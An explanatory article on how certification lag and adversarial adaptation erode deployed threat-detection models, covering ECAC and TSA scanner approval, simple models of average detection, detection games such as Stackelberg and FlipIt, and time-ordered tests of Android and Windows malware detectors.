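# Certification lag and adversarial adaptation in deployed detection models

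## What a detector's certificate says and how it goes out of date

A detection model is software, usually trained on examples, that flags threats someone may be trying to conceal, such as a bomb in a suitcase or malware in an email attachment. Many operators are not allowed to use one until an authority has certified it, which means formally deciding from test results that it meets a written standard. Certification can take months or years, and the people the detector is meant to catch can change their methods both during that time and after the certificate is issued. How much protection the certificate still offers depends on how fast certified detectors reach the field and how fast adversaries find ways around them.

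Airport baggage screening provides an example. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a body of 44 states, runs a shared laboratory programme for testing security equipment. In January 2026 it announced that software from the company SeeTrue, which looks for prohibited items in baggage scanner images, had met its standard. ECAC's public list of such systems (ECAC, 2026) identifies the product as algorithm version 41.11.0, on two named scanner models, with three types of tray, under an operating procedure dated 17 January 2023. The procedure was almost three years old when the result was announced. The software may be newer, since a developer can submit a later version under an older procedure. Any version after 41.11.0 with a changed algorithm would need its own test.

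According to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), police and customs authorities now seize more firearm parts relative to complete firearms, and 3D printing has helped introduce new designs and materials. Developers train detectors on large numbers of scans, but scans of rare objects such as firearm parts are slow and costly to collect. The assessment behind the article concluded that both the algorithms and the certification systems must keep pace with traffickers.

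### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

A typical detection model computes a score for each bag, and the software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of real threats that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory runs 100 bags containing a threat and 1,000 harmless bags through a detector, and tries three thresholds.

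| Threshold | Threat bags flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.65 | 91 of 100 | 80 of 1,000 | 91% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 95 of 100 | 150 of 1,000 | 95% | 15% |

If the standard requires a detection rate of at least 90% and a false alarm rate of at most 10%, only the middle setting passes. Suppose a new kind of threat then appears and makes up one in five of all threats, and the detector flags only 40% of these new threats. The overall detection rate falls to 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 81%, well below the standard. The false alarm rate is still 8%. Real threats are rare and a missed one sets off no alarm, so the staff at the checkpoint see nothing unusual. Lowering the threshold might recover some of the loss, but it would increase false alarms and change the settings that the laboratory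 tested.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes the detection standards of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American air passengers. Each standard lists the items that a technology must find, with a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. For an explosive, it also gives the smallest amount that must be found and a range of densities. Government scientists determine these values by making samples of the material, scanning them and mapping the range of their physical properties. Developers then write algorithms to recognise anything within that range. Passing the test is therefore direct evidence only about the threats on the list.

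Few people can check the list of threats that a scanner has to find, although anyone can look up the part number of an approved tray. TSA classifies its standards, and manufacturers must ask their national authorities for access to the European ones (ECAC, 2025).

### Testing and certification

Testing and certification are separate steps, though people often use the words interchangeably. Airports Council International, the airports' trade association, distinguishes them in a working paper for the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. *Strengthening Aviation Security Equipment Testing and Certification Processes* defines testing as a technical evaluation, under simulated conditions, of whether equipment meets a performance standard. Certification is the regulator's decision to let airports use it. The association has an interest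 in complaining that certification has not kept pace with technology, because its members pay for the scanners and want quicker approvals. But its distinction is sound, and ECAC draws the same one. ECAC's laboratories measure performance, ECAC sends the results to its member states, and each state decides for itself. The web page for ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* notes that the evaluation is not an approval or certification.

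News reports do not always reflect this warning. When another AI detector passed the same ECAC standard in April 2026, *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) described the result as a certification that "officially" enabled its use at checkpoints. In the United States, as GAO explains, TSA uses "certification" for an early step in which a government laboratory checks detection performance, and two more rounds of testing follow before the agency buys anything. An American certification date and a European approval date therefore mark different stages in a product's life.

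Machine-learning researchers use "certified robustness" to mean a mathematical guarantee that changing an input by less than a stated amount will not alter the model's answer. Unlike product certification, it does not involve a decision by an authority. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users mistake this guarantee for security, although it does not show that the answer is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input.

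### One configuration, one list

An approval of a baggage scanner covers a configuration, the exact combination of hardware, detection software and operating procedure that the laboratory tested. The configuration also includes any accessories that could affect detection. In August 2025 ECAC wrote to the manufacturer Smiths Detection about three configurations of one scanner that used the same algorithm and differed only in their trays. The letter, *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), states that the evaluation is "valid only" for those configurations and under the stated operating conditions.

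The list of cabin-baggage scanners that ECAC (2026) updated in July shows the effect. The Analogic ConneCT has eleven entries, which cover ten versions of its explosives-detection algorithm. ECAC gave notice of the first in September 2017 and of the last three in February 2021. By the July update, more than five years later, it had added no newer version of that algorithm.

The rules are this strict because a detection rate is measured on one particular system, and a small software change can shift the scores that determine every alarm. In the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which then certified explosives-detection machines, tested a single unit of each model with a standard set of bags and applied the result to every later copy, according to the National Academies. Their report *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998)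 proposed a way to keep later copies consistent with the tested unit. It called for a "certification baseline", a documented description of the machine as it was when it passed, with which the manufacturer and the regulator could compare every later change.

The testing ECAC requires depends on what has changed. New hardware needs a full test. If the system does badly in the preliminary round, the manufacturer may change it and try again once. New detection software on unchanged hardware can have a shorter test, in which the laboratory replays scans recorded during an earlier full test. This tests the software only against the threats that were in the scanner when those recordings were made. ECAC has a lighter procedure for changes that do not affect detection, such as a new battery.

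ECAC's test results have no expiry date of their own, but ECAC lists a configuration only until the standard it meets becomes obsolete. An approval can therefore lapse without any change in the machine. In a separate list of hold-baggage scanners that meet only expired standards, ECAC (2025) records that its Standard 2 expired on 1 September 2021, after which EU states could no longer use equipment that met nothing newer. By then, one Smiths Detection configuration had been listed for almost twelve years, and one from the Chinese manufacturer Nuctech for just over two. Both approvals ended because the standard expired, regardless of how well either machine still detected threats.

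Standards change, and from late 2026 trace detectors at EU passenger checkpoints must meet a new one called G1, according to Airport Industry-News' *Leidos explosive trace detection system achieves EU security standard*. Leidos, which supplies more than 750 of these detectors across Europe, has to change the software on its fielded units to comply.

### Wear, drift and deliberate response

A certificate can stay formally valid while the detector's performance declines. The US National Research Council's *Life-Cycle Management Plan* (1998) advised regulators to plan for changes in both the equipment and the threats. For a detection model, it helps to divide the causes of decline more finely, because each calls for a different remedy.

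A certificate can go out of date because the equipment wears. In 2015 and 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports and retested them in its laboratory. GAO reported that some no longer met their requirements, and officials attributed this to poor maintenance. Repairs can fix this, after which the original test results describe the machine again.

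Ordinary data also change over time. Travellers buy new kinds of laptop and pack different food, so luggage now contains objects that were not in a model's training data from five years ago. Researchers use the term concept drift for any change in the data over time that makes a model's training out of date, whether or not the change is deliberate. When it is not deliberate, retraining on recent examples generally helps until habits change again.

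In adversarial adaptation, people deliberately change their behaviour to avoid detection. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines machine-learning systems with millions of users and concludes that benchmark scores rest on the assumption that an attacker's abilities never change. Developers can often retrain a model on a newly discovered attack, but attackers then switch to new ones. The paper also reports that updates were slow even without a regulator involved. Other software had come to depend on the old model's outputs, so engineers had to run old and new versions side by side, and known weaknesses remained for long periods. The paper gives no durations and draws on one organisation's systems, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of its size.

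Of these processes, only adaptation speeds up because the detector works. A scanner's parts wear out and passengers buy new laptops whether or not it catches smugglers. Smugglers have little reason to change a method that still succeeds, but once a detector starts catching people, those who carry on have a strong reason to look for another. Some may give up instead, since attackers weigh the likely gain against the effort, and Evtimov and colleagues want defenders to target that calculation. A successful detector can therefore reduce the number of attempts and still shorten its own useful life against those that remain.

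In practice it can be hard to tell drift from adaptation. According to GAO, homemade explosives began to replace military ones as terrorists' preferred tool in the early 2000s, and they challenged the screening technology of the time. Terrorists may have been responding to the scanners, or they may have used what they could buy, since the ingredients are often common commercial goods. The record doesn't show which, and the motive behind the rise in firearm parts and 3D-printed weapons is just as unclear. In either case the old test is a weaker guide to how well the detector finds the new threat, but only a deliberate response gives reason to expect another change soon after the detector catches up.

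### Where the clock starts

Certification lag is the time from when a new threat appears, or a new model version is frozen, to when a certified detector that deals with it is in use. Adaptation time is the time from when a detector enters use to when adversaries have a working way around it. Both are hard to date in practice. Published figures for lag start from different events, and a later start gives a shorter lag.

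| Event | What a count starting here leaves out |
|---|---|
| Threat first seen | The time when the threat existed and defenders did not know of it |
| Standard written | The study of the threat and the drafting of the standard |
| Model frozen | The development of the software as well |
| Approval given | Testing and certification as well, so that only the roll-out remains |
| Deployment finished | Everything, so this event serves only as an end point |

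The choice of end point matters as much. TSA approved one standard for body scanners in January 2012, began to deploy equipment that met it in October 2014 and finished in September 2017. The lag was 33 months to the first airport and 68 months to the last. The starting date can also mislead. Officials signed an earlier body-scanner standard only after purchasing had begun, because nobody with the authority to sign it had been available. GAO's range of two to seven years for American screening equipment covers development, certification, testing and deployment, but not the time before there was a standard to meet. In a time-ordered test, researchers train a model on older data, test it on newer data and count time from the last day of the training data.

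Adaptation time is even harder to measure. Defenders usually know when they first noticed a way to evade their detector, but it may have worked long before then, so the recorded time is often too long. Records of successful evasion also leave out detectors that nobody has evaded yet, which makes adversaries look faster than they are.

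## Mathematical models of the race between approval and evasion

A small model can show how much certification lag and adaptation time each affect average detection. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate what happens when approval speeds up or adversaries adapt more slowly.

### Average detection over a version's life

Suppose a new version of a detector flags a share d0 of real threats on the day it enters use, but only d1 once adversaries find a way around it. The time this takes is unpredictable, so the model treats adaptation time as random, with a mean of A months. The simplest choice is an exponential distribution, in which adversaries who have not yet succeeded are as likely to succeed in one month as in any other. The chance that a version is still unbeaten after t months is then e^(−t/A). If A is 6 months, that chance is 61% after three months, 37% after six months and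 about 0.25% after three years.

The expected detection rate at month t is therefore d1 + (d0 − d1)e^(−t/A). If the operator replaces each version after R months with one that adversaries have not yet beaten, averaging over the R months gives

average detection = d1 + (d0 − d1) × (A/R) × (1 − e^(−R/A))

The factor (A/R)(1 − e^(−R/A)) is the share of its service life that a version can expect to spend unbeaten.

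With d0 = 0.95, d1 = 0.60 and A = 6 months, a version that serves for 36 months spends about 17% of that time unbeaten, and average detection is 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.17, or about 0.66. If each version serves for three months, the unbeaten share rises to 79% and average detection to about 0.88. Operators on either schedule could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate on the first day, but the one on the 36-month schedule runs a beaten detector for about 30 of those months.

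Modestly shortening a long service life raises the average only slightly, and the large gains come when the service life gets close to the adaptation time. Cutting the service life from 36 months to 24 raises the average by less than three percentage points, while cutting it from 12 months to 6 raises it by seven.

This formula depends only on the ratio of R to A, so doubling the time adversaries need has the same effect as releasing twice as often. Some ways of slowing adversaries don't involve certification. In tests of deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and setting. They suggest that a system should stop responding to someone who has submitted several wrong inputs, which makes each further attempt harder.

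### When adversaries get a head start

The formula applies when adversaries start work on a version on the day it is deployed. If they can start L months earlier, the chance that the version is still unbeaten at deployment is e^(−L/A), and the second term of the formula is multiplied by that factor.

| Service life of each version (R) | No head start | Head start of 1 month | Head start of 12 months |
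|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 12 months | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3 months | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

If adversaries have a twelve-month head start, releasing new versions more often hardly helps. There is an 86% chance that they have beaten any given version before it starts screening bags, and even continuous replacement could not raise the average above 0.65. A regulator could keep several versions in the queue at once and approve one every three months, but would gain little if adversaries had access to each version during a year in the queue.

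The head start L begins only when adversaries can buy the product, try it in a country that approved it sooner, or study an older version with the same weaknesses. If a new version exists only at the manufacturer and in a government laboratory, adversaries have no head start, however long the tests take. Slow approval then does harm through R, because operators keep the old version while they wait. The effect of a head start also depends on A, the average time adversaries take to adapt. With a head start of one year, a version is very likely to be beaten before it enters use if adaptation takes six months on average, but has a 61% chance of entering use unbeaten if adaptation takes two years.

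### Assumptions that carry the result

The exponential distribution implies a constant hazard, so the chance of success is the same every month. If adversaries instead always need exactly six months, the 36-month cycle still averages 0.66, but the three-month cycle averages 0.95 because every version is retired before anyone can beat it. If adversaries also have a twelve-month head start, they can beat every version before it is deployed, and both cycles average 0.60. The shape of the distribution therefore matters a great deal when versions serve for weeks but little when they serve for years.

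Each release must also make the adversaries' existing method less effective, or the operator gains nothing. If each release has an even chance of blocking that method, the three-month average falls from 0.88 to 0.80.

The formula also includes only one evasion method, which every adversary learns at the same moment. In practice a method may spread slowly, and some people will never hear of it, so detection would fall more gradually. Detection could also fall sooner, because several groups may be searching at once. If three groups search separately, each needing six months on average, and share what they find, the first success comes after two months on average. The three-month cycle then yields 0.78. Further discoveries could also push detection below d1.

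Finally, releases in this model are free and never go wrong, so the formula, taken literally, favours a new version every hour. In practice, a faulty update can disable a working detector, and testing, the usual protection against this, takes time.

### How many trials a certificate needs

A laboratory that wants 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of threats of one type needs 59 independent trials if the test allows no misses. A detector with a true detection rate of p passes n trials with probability p^n, and one right at the 95% limit should pass no more than 5% of the time. Fifty-eight trials are too few because 0.95^58 is just above 0.05, while 0.95^59 is just below it.

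| Detection rate to demonstrate | Trials without a miss, one threat type | Trials for twenty types |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 580 |
| 95% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 99% | 299 | 5,980 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good product can easily fail a test that uses them. A detector with a true rate of 97%, comfortably above the standard, has only about a 17% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss, and practically no chance of doing so for all twenty types. To have a 90% chance of passing the whole set, a detector would need a true rate of about 99.99%.

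A laboratory can make its test fairer by allowing some misses and running more trials. By a standard approximation, a test needs more than 800 trials per threat type to fail a detector with a 95% detection rate nineteen times in twenty and pass one with a 97% rate nine times in ten. If the better detector's rate is 96%, the test needs about 3,700. Singh (2026) explains in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the margin the test has to resolve. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out an event rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% takes nearly 23,000 trials on average. Singh adds that spreading a fixed number of trials over more categories leaves less evidence about each. The trials must also be independent, so 59 scans of one object in nearly identical bags do not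 count as 59 trials.

If a laboratory can run 50 threat trials per working day (also an invented figure), it would finish the 1,180 trials in about five weeks. The fairer test, with more than 16,000 trials for twenty types, would take well over a year. If adversaries can obtain the version during testing, these testing times would give them roughly the one-month and twelve-month head starts in the earlier table. Replaying recorded scans, as ECAC sometimes allows, saves much of this work.

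More trials make the laboratory more certain of d0, the detection rate it measured. Singh proves that a finite assessment cannot by itself bound what happens after it ends.

### Detection as a game

The formula above treats an adversary's success as random, like a component failure. Game-theoretic models instead assume that adversaries choose their actions to serve their goals. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early paper on detection, describes a game between two players. One trains a classifier to separate malicious items from innocent ones, and the other can disguise the malicious items. Each disguise lowers the adversary's payoff, so the adversary uses one only if getting past the classifier is worth more than that loss. A spammer, for example, will not change a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

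Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, which they admit is unlikely in practice. They also focus on the case where each side moves once. The adversary finds its best response to a classifier designed without adversaries in mind, and the defender then builds a new classifier that accounts for that response.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that anticipates the spammer's response on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first and all 481 once the simulated spammer responded, while the new filter missed 93 of the altered messages. In another scenario, with different limits on the spammer, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164. The new filter blocked at most one legitimate message in each scenario. These are large improvements, but Dalvi and colleagues measured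 them before the spammer had responded to the new filter.

The game was also played over many rounds with a simplified spammer, and it never settled. The filter's performance swung between two levels, because each side's adjustment recreated the conditions for the other side's previous adjustment. The adversary-aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the defender had to keep changing it.

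The game's turns have no set length, so it cannot predict how many months a detector will last. Its main lesson about timing is that a developer who retrains on last month's threats is preparing for adversaries who were responding to the previous detector. Dalvi and colleagues point out that earlier learning methods for concept drift do not let the drift depend on the classifier itself.

### Committing first

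A certified detector stays the same for months or years while adversaries study it. Economists call this kind of contest a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied it to spam filters, with a defender who chooses the filter that will do best after a rational spammer has seen it and responded. They contrast this with games in which both sides move at once, where the defender's strategy can fail badly if the adversary can probe the filter first.

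The approach assumes that the attacker knows the defender's model completely and that the defender knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) sets out. Real attackers usually know less than that about a detector, and defenders certainly know less about their attackers. The approach is still common. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) calls it the natural choice for security settings and illustrates it with a ranger who commits to a patrol plan before poachers choose where to go.

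Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on real email in date order, training on samples from the oldest 4,000 messages in each collection and testing on the rest. On three collections that covered roughly three to seven years, two of their three commit-first filters beat ordinary ones on a score that combines missed spam with false alarms. On a fourth, which covered only a few months of 2007, most methods did about equally well. The researchers think the messages had hardly changed. The pattern fits the idea that planning for a response helps more the longer a model stays in use. This evidence is indirect, though, because the senders were responding to other filters, if to any. The best commit-first filter did barely better than one based on simultaneous moves, winning 16 of their statistical comparisons and losing 14.

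Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied when a defender can compute a good first move in *Strategic Classification* (2015). In their game, the defender publishes a rule, and the person facing it may change their data at a cost that both sides know. They doubt that secrecy can replace a robust rule, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. For some kinds of cost, including those where each state has a fixed cost however a person reached it, they give an efficient algorithm for finding a near-optimal rule. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. No efficient algorithm can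 always find such a rule unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

In simple cases, the defender's best first move is to set a stricter threshold. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at scores above 0.65, and adversaries can lower their scores by up to 0.15. A defender who expects this sets the threshold at 0.50. But innocent travellers do nothing to lower their scores, so more of them set off alarms. With the invented laboratory figures used earlier to explain thresholds, this change raises the false alarm rate from 8% to 15%, so the detector fails a standard that allows 10%.

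In commit-first models, the measure of a detector is therefore d1, its performance after adversaries respond, while a laboratory test with a fixed list of threats measures d0. The two measures can rank products differently. The detector from the first example starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.60, while a sturdier one might start at 0.90 and fall only to 0.70. With the same adaptation time, the sturdier detector averages 0.73 over a 36-month service life and the other averages 0.66. If the operator replaces versions every three months, the order reverses, and the sturdier detector averages 0.86 and the other 0.88. A standard that requires 95% in the laboratory would exclude the sturdier detector, even where recertification is slow enough to make it the better choice.

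### How speed decides who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whether the defender moves first depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, the provider leads, and spammers do best to design messages that get past that filter. If the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the filter they observed will be replaced before their next change. They then have to anticipate how the provider will react to their messages, so the spammers lead and the provider follows.

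Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two sides settle into the outcome that matches their relative speeds. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, following is never worse than leading, because the follower chooses after seeing the other side's move. In one of their examples, a defender predicts a numerical score and people can shift their data by up to two standard deviations. By their formula, this manipulation adds 60% more error to the predictions when the defender leads than when it follows. When people can shift their data by no more than one standard deviation, the order makes no difference.

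Interests in that example are only partly opposed, and the people being scored also do better when the defender follows. These conditions fit loan applicants better than smugglers. The proofs also require a large gap between the two speeds and a defender who can observe how fast the other side adapts, and they assign no cost to updates. Online platforms, which Zrnic and colleagues had in mind, come close to meeting these requirements. In their model, the defender chooses the update speed. For a certified detector, the certification process largely determines that speed, and a defender who needs a year to replace a version will lead against any adversary who adapts in less than a year.

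### Renewing control against a hidden opponent

The games so far leave out operators' daily uncertainty about whether adversaries have already found a way round the detector. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a game devised at the security company RSA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models this uncertainty. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but neither can see the other's moves, and a player discovers who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is their share of time in control minus their average cost of moving.

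A defender's move might be a password change or, for a detection model, the release of a version that defeats the adversaries' current method. One of the paper's results connects to the average-detection formula. When one player moves at random times and the other at regular intervals, the regular player's share of control is (1 − e^(−λδ))/(λδ), where δ is the interval and λ is the random player's rate of moving. Substituting R for δ and 1/A for λ gives the share of its service life that a version spends unbeaten.

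Unlike that formula, *FlipIt* includes a cost for each release. Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each from a random starting point, and each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving per unit of time. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing speed alone, the player with the higher cost per move scores zero. If a move costs the defender 1 unit and the attacker 1.5, the defender moves every 3 units of time and the attacker every 4.5. The defender is then in control two-thirds of the time and scores one-third. If the costs are reversed, the defender is in control only one-third of the time and scores zero. Certification raises the defender's cost per move but not the attacker's.

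A defender who moves often enough can also make the attacker give up. If the attacker learns nothing during the game, this happens when the interval between the defender's moves is shorter than twice the attacker's cost of taking the resource, measured in units of time in control. The attacker then holds the resource too briefly to recover that cost. In the average-detection formula, adversaries keep trying however little a success is worth, so the formula may underestimate what frequent releases achieve, provided those releases are cheap.

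In *FlipIt*, a defender who moves on a fixed schedule does poorly against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved, unless the moves are very frequent. The attacker can move just after each one and stay in control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that exponentially distributed gaps between moves remove this advantage, because the time of the last move then doesn't help predict the next. In simulations, adding a fixed wait before each random gap improved the defender's score by a further 15% to 140%. These results apply only partly to detectors, because an attacker in *FlipIt* regains control as soon as they move, whereas someone facing a new detector version usually has to find a new way to evade it. Publishing the release date therefore does much more harm when the old method needs only a small change than when the search for a new one takes months.

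Van Dijk and colleagues also conclude that defenders should monitor their systems often, because information about the attacker helps them time their moves. A defender who quickly learns that an attacker has taken control can renew at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. Operators of detection models have less of this information than most defenders because they seldom learn of a miss.

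## Time-ordered tests of malware detectors

To apply the average-detection formula, a regulator needs to know how quickly a model's detection rate falls after its developers freeze it. Malware provides the best long-run data, because researchers can store a malicious file, date it and scan it again years later. AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps, held more than 8.5 million apps from 2010 to early 2019. VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products, records the day it first received each file.

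Malware writers also want to avoid detection. *Trident* (2026) describes how they revise their programs as detectors improve, so that a model trained at one moment gradually gets worse. A time-ordered test measures how a frozen model's performance changes over time. Independent laboratories' monthly tests of antivirus products don't measure this, because vendors constantly update the products.

### How a random split leaks the future

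Researchers usually test a classifier on randomly chosen data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide their samples at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This works well if next year's data will look like this year's. But malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training data. The model then only has to recognise relatives of programs it was trained on, even when the family first appeared after a real model would have been frozen.

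Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, and scored them with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and is low if either one is low. Under ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on the 2015 and 2016 apps, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

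"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" proposed three rules that later studies still use. First, every training sample must be older than every test sample. Second, the malicious and harmless samples within each test period must come from the same dates, because a model that sees old malware beside new harmless apps can succeed by recognising the newer version of Android. Third, the share of malware in the test must be close to its real-world share, which the paper estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

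The last rule matters because F1 depends on the share of malware in the test data. Suppose a detector flags 90% of malware and 5% of harmless apps. In a test of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, it flags 90 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.77. If 900 of the apps are malware, it flags 810 malicious apps and 5 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.94. The detector is the same in both tests, but the second score makes it look ready for use. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware.

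### One score for a whole period

A time-ordered test produces a score for each month, and two detectors' curves can cross. To compare them, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = 1/(N−1) · Σ [P(k+1) + P(k)]/2

Here P(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N−1. Each term is the average of the scores in two neighbouring months, so AUT is the average height of the curve. The following example uses two invented detectors.

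| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.715 |
| Detector B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.726 |

For detector A, the four averages are 0.87, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.56, and their mean is 0.715. Detector B starts much lower but declines more slowly, and its mean over the five months is slightly higher. Over the first three months alone, A would score higher, at 0.82 to B's 0.745. The same reversal occurred in the average-detection model, where the sturdier detector was the better choice only if it stayed in service long enough.

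Pendlebury and colleagues found that Drebin did better than a deep-learning detector in the first few months after training, but the deep-learning detector scored higher over 24 months, with an AUT (area under time) of 0.64 compared with 0.58 for Drebin.

A detector that declines slowly and one that collapses halfway through the test can have the same AUT, though a regulator would want to tell them apart. F1 also combines missed threats with false alarms, which a detection standard limits separately. AUT can also be calculated for any other measure, and for Drebin's detection rate it is 0.48. Drebin, which had an F1 of 0.91 in a conventional test, therefore missed about half the malware over two years.

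### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, ran a much longer test. They collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. They trained four standard kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to measure initial performance. They then tested the models, without retraining them, on a near period, 2016 to 2017, and a far period, 2018 to 2025. The table gives the averages for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and had the best initial score.

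| Test period | F1 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 36% | 1.3% |

The other three models declined similarly, and all four had an average F1 between 0.42 and 0.48 in the far period. As LightGBM missed more malware, its false alarm rate fell. An operator who judged the detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

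F1 declined unevenly. It fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. The 2016 and 2017 results are so far apart that most of the loss must have occurred between those two years. A constant monthly rate of decline would fit this record badly, and so would a certificate length based on the average decline.

Some of the fall in F1 may come from how the dataset was built. Haque and colleagues departed from the rule about realistic proportions and aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps because they wanted to include many malware families. They could not find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. F1 drops when malware is scarcer, and both sharp falls occurred in years when the dataset was short of malware. The detection rate doesn't depend on the proportion of malware, so its fall from 98% to 36% is firmer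 evidence that detection got worse.

The speed of decay also depends on the dataset. Haque and colleagues repeated the test on an older collection of apps, API Graph, with training data from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 on apps from 2013 to 0.67 on apps from 2014, then levelled off, averaging 0.68 for 2015 to 2018. An annual rate of decline calculated from one of these datasets would not hold for the other, let alone for a baggage scanner.

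More recent tests also find decay. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. The paper proposes a group of AI agents that run each app and judge what it does, without training on the older samples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, but their detection rate dropped to about 77% in 2021. The comparison may favor the agents, because a general-purpose model available in 2026 has probably learned from material written after 2021, which would break the rule that training data must be older than test data. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found clear decay in another large Android collection, though models that combined several kinds of information about each app did better over long gaps than the best model using only one.

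### Evasive files in EMBER2024

The Android tests cover years, but many certification decisions depend on what happens in the first few months. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) tests detection over this shorter period. Its dataset has more than 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files that VirusTotal first received between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers trained a LightGBM model on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 94.5% of the malware. They concluded that such models resist several weeks of drift. Taken alone, this result suggests that a three-month wait for approval would do little harm.

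The model handled one group of files badly, which the average does not show. Joyce and colleagues assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that five or more unrelated products flagged when the files were scanned again at least 30 days later. They also picked out 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data. They tested the model on each group together with the same 303,000 harmless files.

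The metric for these tests was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of the detector's alarms that are correct across all detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1. The model scored 0.90 on the new families but only 0.57 on the files that antivirus products had missed.

It scored 0.997 on the full test set, but half of that set was malware, and this measure, like F1, falls when malware is rare. The new families are a fairer comparison, since they made up only about 1% of the files in their test. The model did much worse on the evasive files than on the new families, even though the evasive files had a slight advantage at about 2% of their test.

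Age does not explain the result either. The evasive files came from all 64 weeks, so most of them appeared during the months that the training data covered. The model performed poorly on them even though it had trained on ordinary malware from the same weeks. A test that measures only how performance changes over time would have missed this weakness. So would a certificate based on a representative sample of malware, because evasive files are rare in such a sample.

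Here, "evasive" means that antivirus products missed the files, which is why Joyce and colleagues chose them. Nobody checked whether the people who wrote them were trying to avoid detection. Some presumably were, while others may just have written something unusual.

### When the dates are wrong

All these tests rely on dates, and a Windows program can have two. One is the compile timestamp, which the build software writes into the file. The other is the first-seen date, the day a service such as VirusTotal first received the file. EMBER2024 uses the first-seen date to separate training data from test data. Researchers without access to VirusTotal's records may have only the compile timestamp.

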